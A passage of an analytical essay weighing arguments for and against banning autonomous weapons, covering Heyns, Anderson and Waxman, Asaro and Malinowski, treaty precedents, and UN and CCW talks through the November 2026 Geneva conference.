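Human Rights Watch (2012) also objected that replacing soldiers with machines could make it easier to go to war and shift the burden of fighting onto civilians. Heyns developed this argument, noting that people are reluctant to die, to lose relatives and to kill. He thought autonomous weapons could weaken all three restraints on the side that has them. Voters might stop paying attention, leaving war a largely financial or diplomatic matter for the government. Heyns also questioned whether unmanned weapons are a cheaper alternative to ground troops. If the public would never have supported an invasion, the real alternative may have been to use no force.

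Anderson and Waxman found this objection morally misconceived. In their view, withholding technology that would protect soldiers or civilians, for fear that leaders would then fight too often, uses those people as "hostages" to pressure politicians. They added that the objection would also condemn drones, high-altitude bombing and anything else that makes war less dangerous for soldiers or civilians. They also argued that force is sometimes needed to stop aggression or atrocities, and that how much war there is depends far more on politics, law and diplomacy than on particular weapons. They do not discuss the objection in their 2017 chapter.

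The comparison with hostages is strongest for soldiers who are already fighting and whose government refuses them a safer weapon. It is weaker when a government is deciding whether to start a war, because Anderson and Waxman leave out the people who would be killed in a war that only the new weapon made politically possible.

Heyns cited their 2012 essay for the point about drones and bombing, and wrote that it "does not withstand closer scrutiny". He distinguished between reducing the risk to soldiers and removing it altogether. He doubted that "war" was still the right word if one side faces no danger and bears only a financial cost, which he called one-sided killing. This argument doesn't separate autonomous weapons from drones very well, because a drone pilot working from a base in Nevada is already about as safe as a programmer. Heyns himself wrote that autonomous weapons take problems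 already present with drones to their extreme. Autonomy would also remove the need for a person to decide on each killing, and would let a state keep up many more attacks with the same staff.

He also argued that total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people, because wars could become more frequent. This argument does not depend on the meaning of war. Suppose that ten wars in a decade kill 1,000 people each, or 10,000 altogether, and that new weapons reduce the toll to 600 per war. Total deaths would still rise if wars became more than about 1.67 times as frequent (1,000 divided by 600). Seventeen wars, for example, would kill 10,200 people. If the weapons saved only 100 lives per war, total deaths would rise once the number of wars grew by little more than 11 per cent.

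Total deaths can also fall while deaths on one side rise. If 400 of the original 1,000 people killed in each war were soldiers of the country with the new weapons, and all the lives saved were theirs, fifteen wars would kill 9,000 people instead of 10,000, but deaths on the other side would rise from 6,000 to 9,000.

The fall to 600 is also an assumption. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that AI weapons may be more precise, but object that the machines would systematically use all the force the law permits. Since the law allows armies to kill enemy soldiers who have not surrendered or been disabled, such a weapon might spare civilians and still raise the death toll. But these sums also leave out any deaths that a war prevents. An intervention that kills 600 people and stops a massacre of 5,000 would be one of the desirable uses of force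 that Anderson and Waxman had in mind.

It is difficult to tell from the number of strikes whether remote weapons have already made the use of force more frequent. Heyns observed that armed drones had moved easily beyond recognised battlefields, and the United States has used them in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Measuring their effect would require knowing what the United States would have done without them. It might have sent commandos or piloted jets, which could have killed more people, or it might have done nothing.

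The 2011 intervention in Libya offers more specific evidence. Armed drones joined the war only after the bombing had begun, so they did not start it. In June the Obama administration told Congress that the American operations were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. Its reasons included the absence of American ground troops and the low risk of American casualties. The safety of American forces had helped the government keep fighting without a vote, much as Heyns feared. But piloted aircraft made this possible as well as drones, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it. Crootof suggests that compulsory compensation might restore some restraint by making force more expensive to use when attackers risk fewer of their own lives.

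## Does gradual rule-making favour powerful states, and what have states done since?

Anderson and Waxman expected a ban on autonomous weapons to fail for practical reasons, and even people who accept every moral objection to the weapons may share that doubt. The two argued that nobody could reliably say where automation ends and autonomy begins, that the states that mattered most had the least reason to sign, and that some signatories would cheat. A state that complied would also give up any protection the technology might have offered civilians.

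### Where automation ends

Suppose a ship's gun aims at an incoming missile by itself and a sailor has four seconds to stop the gun. A treaty that counts the sailor as being in control would let a government call any weapon lawful by seating someone beside it, but a treaty that doesn't would ban a defence that few navies would give up. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a short 2013 Lawfare post, Anderson and Waxman said the difficulty lies in how people and machines work together in practice, not in the wording of a definition.

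Asaro thought drafters could define autonomous weapons clearly enough and then argue about borderline cases, such as missile defences. Many treaties work this way. Anderson and Waxman accept that proportionality has no formula and still expect commanders to apply it, so vagueness alone cannot make a rule unworkable. Vagueness is a bigger problem for a ban, because somebody has to detect breaches. Inspectors can count landmines in a warehouse, but a state could switch off a human veto with a software update after they leave.

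Asaro also complained that Anderson and Waxman had assumed their conclusion. Their 2012 draft called the evolution of these weapons "inevitable but incremental". He replied that calling the weapons inevitable makes a ban look pointless before anyone has discussed it. He argued that inventions look inevitable only in hindsight. Many attempts to sell the light bulb failed, and its eventual spread depended on power companies and on other appliances such as toasters. He was too harsh in saying that Anderson and Waxman offered no arguments, since they had pointed to pressures such as the speed of combat. But those pressures only explain why armies will want the weapons, and states have banned poison gas even though armies wanted it.

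Asaro then used their account of small steps against them, arguing that an army that accepts each small step can slide into something it would have rejected at the outset. He wanted a fixed boundary, with a human meaningfully involved in every decision to use lethal force. Weapons reviews are a partial answer, because reviewers test each model against the law rather than against the previous model. The reviews can stop the slide only if the law already contains a boundary, and Asaro and his opponents disagree about whether it does.

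### Landmines, lasers and nerve gas

Asaro cited the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as evidence that bans can work. He conceded that neither had ended the use of these weapons, but wrote that manufacturers found it harder to make them profitably and that armies could not use them without repercussions abroad. American conduct supports his argument. The United States never joined the 1997 landmine treaty, yet it has laid almost no anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War.

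Russia, which also stayed out of the landmine treaty, has mined large parts of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. The treaty therefore influenced at least one powerful state that never signed it, but lost several members once they felt threatened. A rich army with better weapons could also give up mines without losing much, but it might lose more by giving up a weapon whose advantage is speed.

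Tom Malinowski, then Human Rights Watch's Washington director, gave a better precedent for a preemptive ban, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Anderson and Waxman (2012) printed his reply to them in full in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems*. He pointed out that states banned these lasers even though the technology behind them has acceptable civilian uses. No army had yet used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. However, it covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, and autonomy is harder to isolate than that design purpose.

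Malinowski's most distinctive objection was that autonomous weapons would remove a check on dictators, whose troops may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. He named Syria's Bashar al-Assad as a ruler who might exploit this. Anderson and Waxman answered that Assad did not need sophisticated robots to kill civilians, and that his commanders' morals would not decide what he did. They thought American warnings were keeping him from using chemical weapons, and doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention was. Their answer holds only for dictators whose troops would obey an order to shoot civilians.

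Later events in Syria do not fully support either side. In August 2013, despite the warnings, Assad's forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. Syria, which had not yet joined the Convention, did so within weeks under threat of American strikes, and inspectors then oversaw the destruction of the stockpile it declared. The threat of force brought Assad into the treaty, and the treaty gave inspectors the authority to do their work, but he still cheated, and in 2017 the Syrian air force used sarin again.

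Malinowski also doubted that Russian and Chinese generals would share codes and "trade notes" with NATO about programming weapons to obey the law. Anderson and Waxman called it a "rosy assumption" that such states would comply with a ban. Each doubt counts against both a ban and gradual standards. Allies do have the advantage of being able to start setting standards without Russia or China, but those standards then restrain only governments that were already willing.

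### Who writes the rules?

Another objection to a plan that begins with military allies is that if standards develop from what leading armies do, those armies write the rules while other people bear the risk.

In his 2013 report to the United Nations, Heyns argued that talk of "riskless war" implied that only the lives of people on the side with the technology counted. He thought the weapons would, at least at first, shift danger onto the other side's fighters and civilians. An enemy that could not reach the user's soldiers might attack the user's civilians instead. He also expected the advantage to be temporary, since other states would buy or build such weapons, some programmed with less care for the law, and armed groups might acquire them too.

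In the *Review of International Studies* in 2018, the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that armies can create standards of acceptable conduct simply by developing and using weapons, without open debate. In air defence, for example, if navies keep treating a supervisor with seconds to react as sufficient human control, others may come to regard that as normal.

Governments that want a treaty have often made the simpler complaint that progress is too slow. Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said in November 2026 that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

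In the Lawfare post, Anderson and Waxman defended putting states at the centre, arguing that standards have more force when they arise among the states already leading the technology, even if this seems odd to people who look to UN human rights bodies for legitimacy. They are right that a rule rejected by every state with the weapon will protect few people. But their argument about effectiveness doesn't answer the objection that the process is unfair. Powerful states may accept a rule because it barely restricts them. Under Anderson and Waxman's plan, the countries most likely to face these weapons would join the conversation only after allies had shaped the standards.

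In 2016 Anderson offered hypotheses about why states without such weapons wanted a treaty. Some might hope to gain time to catch up, some to hold back the United States, and others to trade their support for unrelated benefits. He suggested that some western European governments, secure under American protection, followed whatever cause campaigners had chosen. He called all this speculative. A selfish motive doesn't make a treaty a bad idea, and a country that cannot match a weapon has a legitimate interest in limiting it.

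### A pause instead of a ban

Heyns asked each state to adopt a moratorium on the testing, production, transfer, deployment and use of autonomous weapons. He also wanted a panel of experts to report within a year. In his United Nations report, he cited drones as a warning that some steps are hard to reverse, and he praised the Pentagon's 2012 directive as a moratorium of sorts.

Anderson and Waxman replied the following week. They credited Heyns with presenting the other side better than most supporters of a ban did, but thought his moratorium had many of a ban's faults. It would face the same difficulty in drawing a clear line, attract the states with the least invested in such weapons, and suffer defections by the actors who caused most concern.

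Their objection about lost humanitarian benefits is weaker against a pause, which would only delay those benefits. Heyns also does not list research among the activities to suspend, though he does list the testing that would show whether the benefits are real.

Heyns favoured much the same methods as Anderson and Waxman, including codes of conduct, information sharing and talks between governments. He also accepted that technologies with many uses may be harder to restrict, and that experts had made strong arguments for regulating how armies use a weapon instead of the weapon itself. He disagreed with Anderson and Waxman about whether armies should stop during the talks and whether the UN should lead them.

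### Why not cyber-weapons first?

In 2016 Anderson complained that campaigners had passed over cyber-weapons, and he based this partly on how dangerous they were. Small teams could build them, and some of the weapons could copy themselves from machine to machine beyond anyone's control. Yet governments seemed content with informal talks and expert work such as the *Tallinn Manual*.

Anderson suspected that the difference arose because many states had cyber-weapons or could soon get them, so their officials thought hard about a treaty's drawbacks and whether anyone could enforce it. Autonomous weapons were still an abstraction, which let diplomats argue in sweeping principles. He concluded that a treaty drafted so early would be futile because it could contain only such principles, not rules drawn from experience.

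If he is right that states become reluctant to restrict a weapon once they own it, campaigners have reason to seek restrictions before then, as happened with blinding lasers. His point about abstract rules is stronger, because drafters in 2016 had little experience from which to judge how large an area a weapon should be allowed to search, or for how long.

### What states adopted from 2019 to 2025

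The first international texts were close to what Anderson and Waxman wanted. In November 2019 the members of the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles, which contain no prohibitions. The principles affirm that existing law applies and that states should review new weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites two others: humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command.

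According to *Meaningful human command* (2023), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets and apply force to them. It also proposed banning weapons whose effects users cannot predict well enough. For other systems, it wanted effective supervision, with someone able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

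The ICRC's proposed prohibitions are narrower than the ban Human Rights Watch demanded in 2012. They partly overlap with Anderson and Waxman's idea that early systems should hold fire whenever a person is near the target. But Anderson and Waxman meant this as a way to design a lawful weapon, while the ICRC wants binding law.

The United States kept to national rules and voluntary standards. The Pentagon's revised directive of January 2023 retained the requirement for appropriate human judgment. It still requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and it created a working group to support these reviews. The next month the State Department launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of non-binding commitments on matters such as legal review, testing and training. More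 than 50 governments have endorsed it, including Australia's, but Russia and China have not. Anderson and Waxman had described this process a decade earlier, in which a leading state publishes its principles and its allies adopt them. The process left out the main adversaries, as Malinowski had warned it would.

Meanwhile the UN General Assembly moved towards a treaty. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second, which set up consultations in New York, passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted for the first two and joined Russia in opposing the third. The resolutions are not binding, and voting for more talks does not commit a state to signing a treaty.

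### Geneva, November 2026

CCW experts had until the review conference of November 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument. Their working drafts would have prohibited weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and restricted the targets, duration and area of operation of the rest. In September they adopted a report that Løvold (2026) called "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold, who is with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blamed both governments for weakening the text.

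In October, 50 states including France, Germany and Italy asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the law of armed conflict. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The reluctant states were those with the technology, including the United States and Russia, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

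The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Løvold describes how supporters made concessions during the last night. A proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" it and include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three the draft no longer contained them. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, with its legal status undecided. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

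Anderson and Waxman predicted that the states with the most at stake would stay away from a treaty, and the two most prominent holdouts fit that prediction. The rest of the prediction is less accurate, since France and Germany have large arms industries and also have a lot at stake. The outcome also cannot justify American policy, since the United States can drop its opposition if that is part of what makes a treaty unworkable.

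Supporters may now leave the CCW, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s when consensus talks produced too little. That would probably lead to a treaty without Russia or the United States, which would test Asaro's claim that a ban can change the behaviour of states that reject it.

### Influence or resemblance

There is little evidence that Anderson and Waxman influenced American policy, although it closely resembles their proposals. Asaro and Heyns both cite their 2012 essay, but largely to argue with it. The 2012 directive appeared five months before the Hoover paper, so it cannot have drawn on it. Their first draft predates the directive, but the directive refers to other official documents and not to academic work. The Pentagon had been reviewing weapons for decades and may have extended the practice without their influence.

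In his United Nations report, Heyns urged states to exchange best practices and to disclose how they review weapons, including the metrics they use in tests, even if they keep the results secret. Anderson and Waxman, who disagreed with him on other points, recommended nearly the same thing that spring.

### Forecasts and the battlefield

In 2021 UN investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones were among the weapons used against retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. They said the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that any drone had chosen and killed a person by itself.

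The war in Ukraine offers better evidence about how autonomy spreads. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies have fitted some drones with software that keeps following a target during the final approach. A person usually still picks the target, so most of these drones are not fully autonomous. Anderson and Waxman foresaw that autonomy would develop in small steps and that jamming would encourage this development. They also expected genuine autonomy to remain rare. Activists cited by ABC News say that drones able to strike independently have been used only in select instances. But The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) warns that arms with minimal human oversight may become common.

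Anderson predicted the cost less accurately. In 2016 he expected autonomous weapons to be complex, expensive and dependent on a strong military industry, as large American drones such as the Reaper were. Many attack drones in Ukraine cost a few hundred dollars, and small workshops assemble them from commercial parts. Adding simple targeting software does not require a strong military industry either.

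This mistake affects Anderson's comparison with cyber-weapons, which he considered more urgent partly because they were much easier to make. If autonomous weapons are cheap too, more states and armed groups can acquire them, as Heyns feared, and the long period of national practice Anderson wanted has less time to develop. Cheap weapons built from ordinary components would also make a ban harder to enforce, which supports Anderson's doubts about a treaty.

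Armies have not published figures that would allow a fair comparison between autonomous strikes and strikes by human pilots in similar conditions. Anderson and Waxman's hope that machines would spare more civilians and Human Rights Watch's fear that they would kill more therefore both remain untested in the war so far.
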